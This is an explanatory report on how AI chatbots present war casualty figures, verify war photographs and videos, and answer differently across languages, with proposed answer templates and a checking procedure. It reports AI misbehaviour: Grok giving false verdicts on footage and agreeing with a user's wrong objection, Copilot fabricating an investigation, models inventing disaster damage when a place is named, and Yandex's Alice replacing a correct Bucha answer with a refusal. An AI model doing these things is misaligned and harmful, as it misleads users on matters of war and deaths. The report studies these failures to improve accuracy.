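| 700,000–720,000 | Mediazona and Meduza | Russian military deaths, including unregistered ones | Late September 2026 |
| 490,000 | Mediazona and Meduza | Registered Russian military deaths | Late September 2026 |
| 292,000 | Mediazona, the BBC and volunteers | Russian military deaths confirmed by name | 7 December 2026 |
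| 17,994 | UN mission | Verified civilian deaths in Ukraine | 31 October 2026 |

### Low, best and high estimates

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research project at a Swedish university, gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for each violent event it records. Suppose an army reports four dead in a strike, a monitoring group nine and local officials twelve. The low estimate would be four, the high estimate twelve, and the best estimate nine if the researchers found the monitoring group most reliable. They add up the estimates for each event to get low, best and high totals for a whole war.

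A chatbot could usefully copy this format, but it shouldn't call the range a confidence interval. The range shows how far the reports disagree, and it may not include deaths that nobody reported. The programme's best estimate for the war in Ukraine in 2024 was about 76,000 battle-related deaths on all sides, but registered Russian military deaths alone average about 107,000 a year over the whole war. The programme counts a death only if it has a published report that it can connect to a particular event or period of fighting, and many soldiers die without one.

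### How news outlets present each side's victims

A chatbot also learns from news coverage which tolls to question and whose deaths to describe in detail. In *Media Coverage of War Victims*, AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025) examined more than 14,000 articles that The New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English published in the first year of the Gaza war. They used a language model to find each mention of civilian victims and classify it as one person's story or a description of a group.

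The three Western outlets were more likely to present Israelis as individuals than Palestinians. For Israelis, The New York Times had one individual story for every six group mentions, and for Palestinians, one for every twelve. The odds that a story was about an individual were 41.3% lower for Palestinians in The New York Times, 28.7% on CNN and 14.7% on the BBC. Al Jazeera showed no significant difference. Stories about individual Palestinians were, on average, no less vivid than those about individual Israelis.

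The Western outlets ran roughly as many stories about Israeli casualties as about Palestinian ones, although there were about 20 times as many Palestinian casualties. The attack of 7 October was the subject of 92% of the stories about Israeli casualties. The contrast was even larger for children. By the end of the year the war had killed 38 Israeli children and about 14,000 Palestinian children, but 51% of The New York Times' individual stories about children were about Israelis.

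It isn't obvious that coverage should match the number of casualties. AlShebli and colleagues accept that a sudden massacre at the start of a war will attract extra attention, but argue that this can't explain so large a gap. Israel's ban on independent reporting from Gaza may explain part of the gap, since foreign reporters could visit Israeli families but not Palestinian ones. The comparison also depends on who counts as a casualty. The ratio of 20 to one combines the dead and injured, while the UN figures cited in the study give about 35 to one for deaths alone.

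The researchers also found that Western journalists cast doubt on Palestinian tolls more often than on Israeli ones. Some difference is reasonable, because a ministry run by one of the warring sides produces Gaza's count and outsiders can't easily check it. But a chatbot that adds "Hamas-run" to every Palestinian toll should also say when an estimate of dead fighters comes from the Israeli army. It should mention that independent studies found the ministry's count too low. If it gives the names and ages of one side's victims, it should do the same for the other's where it can.

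### A template for answers

An answer about a toll should give a range, who counted, what they counted, up to when, and whether the true number is probably higher or lower. A developer could give the model this pattern:

"Between [low] and [high] [civilians, soldiers or both] had died by [date]. The low figure comes from [source], which counted [what]. The high figure comes from [source], which estimated [what]. The true number is probably [higher or lower] because [reason]."

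If nobody has made a sound estimate for the latest date, the chatbot can say "at least" and give the range for an earlier one. Asked how many people have died in Gaza, it could answer:

"Gaza's Health Ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, had reported at least 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026. The true number is probably higher. By early January 2025 the ministry had recorded 49,090 deaths, while an independent household survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a likely range of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count includes fighters and civilians, but leaves out many people still under the rubble and most deaths from disease or lack of medical care."

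The survey's estimate was 1.53 times the ministry's count. Applying that ratio to the current toll of 74,812 gives about 114,000, but the ministry has since added many earlier deaths, so it may now be missing a smaller share. The chatbot shouldn't present this calculation as an estimate that somebody has made.

For Ukraine, a user might ask simply how many people the war has killed. No single source covers everyone, so the chatbot has to combine several and show how:

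The available figures add up to roughly 560,000 to 880,000 deaths, most of them Russian soldiers. Journalists at Mediazona and Meduza found at least 490,000 registered Russian military deaths by late September 2026 and estimate 700,000 to 720,000 including unregistered ones. President Zelensky said in February 2026 that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died. An American think tank estimated up to 140,000 by the end of 2025. The UN had verified 17,994 civilian deaths in Ukraine by 31 October 2026. The low end of the total is probably too low, because these figures stop at different dates and miss some deaths, especially of civilians in occupied areas.

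A chatbot that searches in Ukrainian might instead find 24 Канал's *Понад 2 з половиною тисячі російських солдатів* (2026). The page's title includes a question about how many Russians have died in the war, but the article gives 1,667,824, the Ukrainian General Staff's figure for total personnel losses as of 5 December. If the chatbot repeated only that number, readers would mistake wounded soldiers for dead ones, and they wouldn't learn that Ukraine's army made the estimate or how many Ukrainians had died.

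## Checking photographs and videos from a war

A picture can settle a question that the warring sides' statements leave open, as the satellite images of Bucha did, but only if it shows the place and time given in its caption. Many war images online have captions that give the wrong place or time. Peterka and Bohacek (2025), in *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment*, say that out-of-context and misattributed pictures are the leading form of media manipulation.

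On X, anybody can tag Grok in a reply to a post and get an answer within seconds. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to check a post from January and February 2026. This was a 10% sample, so people made nearly half a million requests in two months. Only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "is this true" but not "is this real", a natural way to ask about a picture.

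### How a chatbot looks at a picture

A user who asks "Is this real?" about a photograph or video may want to know whether a camera recorded the scene, whether it was taken at the place and date in the caption, or whether it shows the event in question. A genuine video of a burning airport can still have a false caption.

Fact-checkers usually begin with a reverse image search, which turns a picture's colours, shapes and patterns into a digital fingerprint and looks for matching copies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains that most of the chatbots in a 2025 test instead described the picture in words and searched the web for those words. Many photographs fit the same description. One version of ChatGPT mistook a house damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine because both pictures showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

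The Tow Center gave seven models ten press photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right, though asking for the photographer makes this a strict test. The models did better on places than on dates. Every model also called at least one of these genuine photographs AI-made. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters picture of destruction in Gaza because it had found no copy in reputable outlets. Copilot made up an investigation, including data supposedly read from a file that contained none.

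A chatbot may also judge a picture by its caption and by news about the same event. If many sources report that missiles hit a city, a video of a burning city seems plausible. But fitting the news is weak evidence that the video is real, because people who post false footage choose clips that fit the news.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

During the fighting in May 2025, Grok misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025), an AFP report, adds that Grok said a building on fire in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to India.

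The Indian fact-checking site Alt News quotes other replies in which Grok gave its reasons. On 8 May users asked about the Philadelphia crash footage that television channels had presented as Karachi. Grok answered that it "likely shows the aftermath of Indian missile strikes in Pakistan" and pointed to reports of casualties and a damaged mosque. It mentioned a sign reading "DUNKIN", an American doughnut chain, but dismissed it as possibly from a stray frame. Asked about a clip of a falling jet, Grok cited Indian outlets' reports that India had shot down a Pakistani JF-17 and concluded that the clip probably showed this. Alt News thinks the clip may come from a video game.

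In both replies Grok advised caution, but only after it had given the wrong answer.

*When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) describes a video of a 2015 machine-gun event in Kentucky. Grok placed it in the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur, saying the "sandy desert terrain" matched. When a user objected that India had attacked from the air, Grok agreed and said the video probably showed the aftermath of an air strike. Perplexity correctly said that a picture supposedly showing a destroyed Indian air base was false, but it said the picture showed a chemical factory fire in Rajasthan, when it was actually AI-generated.

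Fact-checkers chose these examples because Grok's answers were wrong, so the examples don't show how often it fails. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study of 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). However, that study covered posts in general, not war footage.

### Israel and Iran, June 2025

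DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* is the largest study of Grok during a war. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June 2025. It used GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 posts related to the conflict, then sorted them by topic. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

The researchers based their finding that Grok contradicted itself, sometimes within the same minute, on its 312 replies about a single AI-made video of a destroyed airport. They didn't check all 130,000 posts for accuracy. Some replies said strikes had damaged the airport, and others denied it. The replies variously placed the scene in Tel Aviv, Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Some misreported the text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

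Early on, 31% of Grok's replies said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Then a community note, a correction that X users write and other users rate, appeared under the post. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and cited it 67 times to say that the video was fake, though a few replies still called it real.

This help is rarely available. Wack and Warren found a visible note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about. X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so readers can't learn from a note that a doubted photograph is genuine.

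### Gaza, summer 2025

Grok made the opposite mistake with recent photographs from Gaza, saying they were old. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*, report that it said an AFP photograph of an emaciated girl was taken in Yemen almost seven years earlier. DW describes another case, in which Grok said a photograph of a girl waiting for food showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on 10 August 2014. An Associated Press photographer had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, and a reverse image search led straight to the agency.

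Many users repeated Grok's answer and dismissed the photograph as a lie. Such mistakes matter especially in Gaza because Israel keeps foreign reporters out, and local photographers supply much of the evidence that doesn't come from either warring side.

### The Iran war of 2026

AI-made pictures were far more common by the next war. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March 2026 that the war might already have set the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Users were also flagging real images as fake.

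ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content Verification* reviews some of Grok's replies but doesn't give an error rate. Grok attributed videos of the school strike in Minab to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. It said photographs of the victims' graves were taken in Jakarta, and gave a different explanation for the same photographs in another reply.

One AI-made video showed missiles raining down and hitting without a sound. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, and gave a date, when asked in English. When asked in Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, a media-literacy expert at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses partly from the words of the question, so changing the language can change the answer.

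Grok did better when a fact-checker had already investigated a claim. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations during the war, and ASL19 found that Grok cited Factnameh in 17 languages, most often about Minab. Grok gave the wrong location for the school footage, but it also passed on the research that had identified the right one.

### When a place name adds damage to a picture

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, provide controlled evidence that a caption can change a model's answer about an image. They showed 27 models satellite, aerial and drone images taken before and after 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. They kept the image and question the same and changed only whether a sentence naming a place was included.

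When requests included no place name, the models reported damage in 7.4% of answers about intact buildings. Adding the real place name raised this to 12.6%, and adding the date of the disaster as well raised it to 21.6%. One model correctly saw no damage in an old picture of Beirut's port, but reported damage once the request included the port's name, because a huge explosion happened there in 2020. Naming a place without a well-known disaster lowered false reports to 2.5%, but the models also detected less of the real damage, 54.5% compared with 68.5%.

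The models seem to have been relying on training data about the disasters. In the models with public weights, the effect disappeared for recent disasters that they didn't recognise.

One part of this study concerned war, although the study wasn't a test of war footage. The researchers showed the models 204 pictures of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries and asked where each was. When the public models mistook a picture from a peaceful country for one from a country with a recent war, they chose Ukraine 58% of the time. They reported damage in 19.3% of answers about pictures they had placed in a war-affected country, compared with 6.9% for pictures they had placed elsewhere.

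A war video on social media nearly always comes with a place name and often a date, so the same effect could easily occur there. Chen and colleagues didn't test street-level video or models that could look up reports, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

### What has improved

Newer models aren't consistently better at resisting the place name. These are some of the results from the same experiment:

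| Model | False damage, no place named | False damage, place and date named | Real damage detected, no place named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.5% | 24.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.2% | 54.4% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.5% | 13.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.4% | 9.5% | 44.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash detected more real damage than GPT-4o and were less affected by the place and date. GPT-6.1 Sol often reported damage that wasn't there, even without a place name. Grok 4.7 rarely did, but it missed more than half of the real damage. The researchers limited the models to brief reasoning where possible, and longer reasoning might change these results.

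Tracing a photograph has also become somewhat easier for chatbots. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, and it identified the place, date and photographer just over a quarter of the time. The test dates from August 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the models of late 2026. Grok has changed since DFRLab and ASL19 studied it, so their examples may not describe its current version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini in Full Fact's before-and-after test, still mislabelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

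Specialised detection tools can help identify AI-made images. On 17 November 2026 a video appeared to show damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the same day that two online tools had found signs of AI in the video, and that one had identified Google's software as the source. General chatbots can't be relied on for this. A year earlier, Gemini had accepted a fake protest picture as genuine, although the picture was made with Gemini, according to an AFP story carried by RNZ (2025). One success doesn't show how often the detection tools are wrong, and they can't detect a false caption on a genuine video.

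### Six steps for checking an image

A developer could give a chatbot the necessary tools and this procedure:

1. Search for earlier copies by matching the image itself, using several still frames if it is a video. A copy from before the event proves that the caption is wrong. Finding no copy doesn't prove that the image is new, or that it is fake.
2. Compare the picture with the claimed place and date. Signs, buildings, shadows and that day's weather can all help. An airline's name on a plane narrows down the place far more than desert sand does.
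3. Look for published checks and read the evidence in them.
4. If the picture may be AI-made, run a detection tool and report its result as evidence, not proof.
5. Find out from other sources whether the event happened.
6. If these steps don't identify the picture, say so and don't give a verdict.

The chatbot should read the evidence behind a fact-check, because fact-checkers also make mistakes that others can exploit. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes eight accounts that mostly reposted an Indian fact-checking organisation. Of their 86 reposts, 44 spread its misleading claim that Al Jazeera had staged footage of a dead body in Gaza.

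Outlets tied to the same government can publish both fake and authentic images, so knowing who published an image isn't enough to judge it. In June 2025 the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted an AI-made video of Tel Aviv in ruins, according to EDMO. But in 2026 The Washington Post checked satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated agencies had released of damage to US bases. It confirmed 109 of them by comparing them with European and commercial satellite images, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The Post left out another 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and it found no sign of manipulation in the images.

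Telling a model to rely only on what it sees can't replace a search for the original, and neither can asking it to describe the visible details, as Mahadevan advises users to do instead of asking "Is this real?" Chen and colleagues tested versions of both ideas. Telling models to use only the image cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but their detection of real damage fell by 21.3 points. Having them describe the visible damage before answering reduced the effect by only 5 points.

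Some users will find it unhelpful when a chatbot declines to give a verdict. Grok declined in only 2.1% of the answered posts that Wack and Warren studied. But a guess can do harm whether it wrongly calls a post true or wrongly calls it false. Among posts that Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4% true, so a chatbot that treated every doubted post as fake would probably mislead people about as often as one that treated them all as real. A chatbot that gives no verdict can still help by explaining what other evidence shows about the event.

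### The video from "Nur Khan"

The Khartoum video is a good test case for these steps. Users shared it after an Indian military briefing on 11 May 2025, with a caption saying it showed huge damage at Nur Khan.

A reverse image search on a few frames would have found a copy that an Instagram account had posted on 31 March, more than five weeks before India's first strikes. That date alone proves the caption was wrong. In the footage itself, Alt News noticed that all the planes were passenger aircraft, although Nur Khan is a military base, and that one had "Sudan" on its tail. A longer copy showed the name of a Sudanese airline, Blue Bird Aviation.

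Benjamin Strick, an expert in open-source investigations, matched the scene to Khartoum's airport for BOOM (2025). In satellite images, one of the wrecked planes was still intact on 30 November 2024 and looked damaged by February 2025. The Instagram caption said that fighting in May 2023 had destroyed the aircraft, which can't be right for that plane. The caption on an earlier copy can therefore be wrong too, even when that copy disproves a new caption. BOOM confirmed the location but said it couldn't verify what had happened there, so a chatbot shouldn't repeat other posts' claims about which side in Sudan's war wrecked the planes.

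By the evening of 12 May, the chatbot could also have found Sharon (2025), published in *Fact Check*, which reached the same conclusion about the location.

None of this means that India missed Nur Khan. India said it had struck the base, and Pakistan listed it among those that Indian missiles had hit. Views From Above's *New satellite imagery* shows damage there. A Washington Post analysis found damage at six or more Pakistani airfields, according to The Free Press Journal's *After New York Times, Washington Post Analysis Of Indian Strikes On Pakistan*. A Pakistani army spokesman said that the air force's assets were safe, and the Khartoum video can't show whether that was true. A chatbot could answer:

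"No, this video shows Khartoum's airport in Sudan. It was already online on 31 March 2025, before the fighting between India and Pakistan began. India did hit Nur Khan. Both countries say so, and a satellite image shows damage there. But this video isn't evidence of how bad the damage was."

Another clip from the same days shows why matching the location isn't enough. In it, a large fire burns on a road, supposedly after Indian missiles had landed near Nur Khan. Full Fact's *Clip of 2023 fire falsely shared as Indian missile attack* (2025) found copies from December 2023, with captions describing a collision between tankers near the base. A chatbot that only matched the road to Rawalpindi would have seemed to confirm the false caption. If it had found no earlier copy, it should have answered: "The place seems to match, but I can't tell when this video was filmed or what caused the fire. Both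 countries say that India struck the base, but I can't connect this video to the strike."

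## Keeping answers consistent across languages

A chatbot should give the same facts about a war in every language. In English, Grok said the AI-made missile video from the Iran war was real, but in Arabic it linked the video to Gaza. Few users would notice such a contradiction, because hardly anyone asks the same question in two languages.

A chatbot's answers can differ between languages for several reasons. Training text differs between languages, and Waight and colleagues showed that adding state media to it can shift a model's answers. A chatbot may also search in one language but not in another, as ChatGPT may have done with English and Persian during the Iran war. And a company can filter answers more strictly in some languages than in others.

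### Which differences are fair

Some differences between a chatbot's answers in different languages are reasonable. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, accept that people may want answers suited to their own culture, but they object when a model gives different facts about a territory depending on the language of the question.

A chatbot describing a war should give the same events, dates, death tolls, named sources and degree of certainty in every language. It can change the amount of background, since a Ukrainian reader already knows where Kharkiv is. It can also change the links, because people can check a page more easily in a language they read.

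A place name used in one language may be ordinary usage or may favor one side. "Kiev" is the normal Russian name for Kyiv, so an answer in Russian can use it. But Russian officials call the city of Bakhmut "Artyomovsk", a name that Ukraine dropped in 2016, and using it takes Russia's side. India calls the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls "Pakistan-occupied", while Pakistan calls one portion of it "Azad", meaning free. Answers in Hindi and Urdu should both use their equivalent of "Pakistan-administered Kashmir" and attribute the other names to the governments that use them.

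A chatbot also shouldn't guess a user's side from the language they write in. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, many Israeli citizens speak Arabic, and tens of millions of Indians speak Urdu. If a chatbot assumed that Russian speakers expected the Kremlin's account and gave it to them, Russian speakers sheltering from Russian missiles in Kharkiv would get it too.

### Twenty statements in 112 languages

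In September 2026, Chupilkin made the largest comparison of languages, testing GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. The test used twenty statements in ten pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement assigns substantial responsibility for the full-scale war to NATO's expansion, and the pro-Ukrainian statement assigns it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in each language, for a total of 67,200 scores.

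Chupilkin calculates a "balance" for each language by subtracting the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so it can run from -100 to 100. If a model gave the pro-Russian statements 15 on average and the pro-Ukrainian ones 85, the balance would be -70.

The balance was -70.49 in Ukrainian and -44.97 in Russian, a gap of 25.52 points. The models favoured the Ukrainian side in every language, including Russian. Chupilkin also scored each country based on its official languages, and the average was -47.92. Russian is only about 3 points from that average and Ukrainian about 23, so most of the gap comes from the models siding especially strongly with Ukraine in Ukrainian. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that Kremlin propaganda has taken over the Russian answers. Russian-language text also includes Meduza, Mediazona and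 writing by Russian-speaking Ukrainians.

Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic, leaned least towards Ukraine, at -27.31. Politics may not fully explain this, because a model that understands a language poorly may give middling scores to everything, which pulls the balance towards zero.

Chupilkin then compared the country scores with three outside measures:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
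|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | -0.707 |

A correlation of 1 or -1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Where a country's languages produced less pro-Ukrainian scores, people tended to like Russia more, and the government tended to support Ukraine less at the UN and give it less aid. The link with UN votes is fairly weak. The language scores account for about 15% of the variation in votes (0.384 squared), compared with 50% of the variation in aid. Countries that share a language also share its score, so they aren't fully separate evidence. But when Chupilkin merged countries with identical languages, all three correlations became slightly stronger.

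Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may explain the pattern. But news written for Polish readers may favour Ukraine simply because most Poles do, and a model trained on that news could pick up the same view without any government planting it. The study didn't trace the cause, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

Agreement scores also differ from ordinary chatbot answers, because someone who asks about the war gets several paragraphs, not a number. Most of the statements are political judgements, such as whether sanctions are justified, and have no settled answer to compare with. The 25-point gap therefore doesn't show that Russian speakers get more false information than Ukrainian speakers do.

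The same language can push different models in opposite directions. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), models made decisions in simulated international crises. Playing in Turkish made Llama-4 much more coercive, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro more cooperative by about as much. Making decisions in a game is different from describing a war, but the result is a reason to avoid fixed corrections, such as making every answer in Russian a little more favourable to Ukraine.

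### Death tolls in Hebrew, Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish

In an older test of factual answers rather than opinions, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes on Palestinians, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes on Kurds. The estimates were 34% lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. For example, if the Arabic answers averaged 20 deaths, the Hebrew ones would average about 13.

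Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) had described the method in a preprint with the same title. For each conflict, they picked ten air strikes at random from the Uppsala programme's database and asked about each strike ten times in each language. A typical question named the attacker, the place and the date, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They left out the war in Ukraine because people in both Ukraine and Russia speak Russian.

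In 29 of 100 Hebrew answers and 38 of 100 Turkish ones, the model denied that the strike had happened, said it didn't know of it or described another event. It did so in only five Arabic answers and no Kurdish ones. Although the question was about bombing by Turkey, a surprising number of the answers in Turkish described 13 Turks killed in a cave, which matches an execution by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

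The descriptions also differed. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

The higher death tolls in the Arabic answers could be as wrong as the lower ones in the Hebrew answers, so averaging the two wouldn't help. When Steinert and Kazenwadel analysed Arabic news coverage for the published version, they found signs that the model had failed to connect individual strikes with the tolls that Arabic outlets reported for them. It may have supplied tolls from better-known attacks, or running totals for a longer period.

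A simpler check with GPT-4 showed the same trends. Both models are now long out of date, and current chatbots can look up a particular strike, so the 34% shouldn't serve as an estimate for them.

Ram's *The Bias in the Machine* compared whole answers about Israel and Gaza from three major chatbots, which were asked in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from the United Kingdom. The answers differed in how they presented facts, whom they held responsible and which sources they used. The chatbots also relied heavily on official state institutions, even when these were spreading contested or misleading claims. Location changed along with language in most of these comparisons, so only comparing the Hebrew and Arabic answers from Israel can isolate the effect of language.

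### The same facts with different verdicts

A chatbot can keep the facts the same and still change its verdict. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a 2019 statement from Ukrainian civil society groups to the newly elected President Zelensky. It listed "red lines" he shouldn't cross, such as negotiating separately with Russia. Smirnov supplied the same English text each time, but asked for an analysis once in Russian and once in Ukrainian.

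Both analyses gave the same date, described the same kinds of signatories and noted that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote. But the Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a professional, pro-Western civic elite and compared them to watchdogs. Smirnov points out that the Russian wording resembles that of Russian state media, which portray such groups as tools of the West.

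Smirnov held only one conversation in each language, and ChatGPT's answers vary between runs, so some of the contrast may be chance. Smirnov also considers whether the model was adapting appropriately to its readers. That could justify explaining an unfamiliar term to one audience, but not telling Russian speakers that these groups undermine democracy and Ukrainian speakers that they protect it.

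A chatbot could give matching answers in every language and still favor one side in all of them. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) started from neutral English statements about events in the Russia-Ukraine war. They measured whether each model's text about an event was closer in meaning to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented texts from news outlets and Telegram. The models had stable leanings of their own, which standard tests of factual accuracy missed.

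### Nothing yet on Hindi and Urdu

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Hindi and Urdu answers about the fighting of May 2025, and the nearest work covers other questions. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch included Jammu and Kashmir in BorderLines, their set of questions about disputed territories, but they tested GPT-4 and older models. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) examined 13 models on general politics in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Balochi and Pashto, but not Hindi. Most of the models leaned liberal-left in English and gave more authoritarian answers in the Pakistani languages.

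This is a serious gap, because the false Karachi story came from Indian television. A chatbot that searched only in Hindi that night would probably have found many reports of an attack and few denials.

### Chatbots made in different countries

People may also get different accounts because they use different chatbots. In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published a test of six chatbots that asked each one seven questions about Russian disinformation in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The project's founder, Samokhodskyi, describes the results in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (2026). Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to a Euronews report by Nilsson-Julien, *Russia's war in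 Ukraine*.

According to Samokhodskyi in The Kyiv Independent, Alice's answers to Russian speakers included claims that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged.

When Samokhodskyi asked about Bucha in English, Alice wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. Better training text wouldn't have solved this problem, since the model could evidently produce the right answer already. A filter seems to have removed it. Samokhodskyi calls this deliberate censorship, although the project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the research doesn't aim to prove intent or infer causes. Still, Russia's laws on "false information" about its army give Yandex a strong reason to install such a filter.

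The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also gave different answers in different languages. It endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven answers in Russian, for example by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup". Samokhodskyi rates its English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, while Nilsson-Julien calls some of them only partly accurate.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, but they created false balance in 5–19% of cases. Each chatbot gave 21 answers across the three languages, so 5–19% is probably one to four answers, too few to rank the chatbots.

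Staff at Russia Matters, a Harvard-based project, put nine questions to five free chatbots on 21 July 2026 for *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026). The chatbots were Claude, DeepSeek, Alice, France's Mistral and Ukraine's Lapathoniia. When asked whether the fighting was a war or a "special military operation", all five called it a war. Four said Russia or Putin started it. Alice replied in Russian that it was best to remain silent, but answered "Russia" when the staff added "In English".

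Six months earlier, Alice had blamed Ukraine when Samokhodskyi asked in Russian. The two tests used different wording, and Yandex may have changed the product between them, but the answers contradict each other on one of the most basic facts about the war.

On other questions, a chatbot's home country predicted its answers poorly. Only Lapathoniia said that Russia had the advantage, while the other four, including Alice, said there was no clear winner. Alice cited the Ukrainian mapping group DeepState on how much ground Russia had gained. Mistral said that Ukraine shared responsibility for the war continuing because it was "resisting".

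Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, found something similar in models that developers had adapted for particular languages. They compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three adapted versions. For each of ten subjects, such as Crimea or Bucha, the model had to divide 100% between the well-supported position and a Russian narrative. When the researchers asked in Russian for a detailed analysis, the averages were:

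| Model | Adapted for | Probability given to the well-supported position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Not adapted | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa also scored 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian and 9.5 points below it in English. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the well-supported position only 30% in Russian, while Saiga gave it 95%. Both listed similar facts, but Saiga identified the Russian arguments as propaganda and Lapa treated them as legitimate historical views. Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Saiga's Russian training text included more writing that rebuts these narratives, but they didn't examine that text.

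The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Gemma wrote in Russian that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian national identity was much stronger than the evidence for the opposing view, but then gave that position 35%. When the researchers asked more conversationally, it gave 75%. The exact ranking may therefore not hold in ordinary use, but developers can't assume that a model adapted for Ukrainian will resist Russian propaganda.

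### Searching in every party's language

A chatbot that searches only in the user's language starts from different evidence for each audience. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) used the BorderLines questions to compare models given Wikipedia passages in the question's language alone with models given passages in English and all the claimants' languages.

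When Command-R answered without retrieved passages, pairs of its answers in different languages agreed 64.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 74.3% with retrieved passages in the question's language and to 78.7% with passages in all the relevant languages. For GPT-4o, passages in the question's language alone lowered agreement from 79.9% to 77.2%.

The researchers also measured whether a model favours a country when answering in that country's language. For example, if a model names the country that controls a territory in 90% of answers in that country's language but in 70% of answers in the other claimants' languages, the relative difference is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. Command-R's difference was 28.7% without added passages. Adding passages in the question's language reduced it to 12.2%, and adding passages in all the relevant languages reduced it to 5.9%.

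These models are old, and Wikipedia, unlike warring governments, asks its editors to write neutrally. When Li, Haider and colleagues later pooled state media from all the claimants, the answers became more consistent but less accurate. A chatbot should therefore search in each party's language and also look for sources independent of both governments. That means searching in at least Ukrainian, Russian and English for the war in Ukraine, and in Hebrew, Arabic and English for Gaza.

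Searching in a party's language can also find evidence against that party's official position. Mediazona, for example, reports in Russian on Russia's war dead. Israeli media reported a senior Israeli officer's remark that the Gaza health ministry's figures were broadly accurate, so a search in Arabic alone might miss it.

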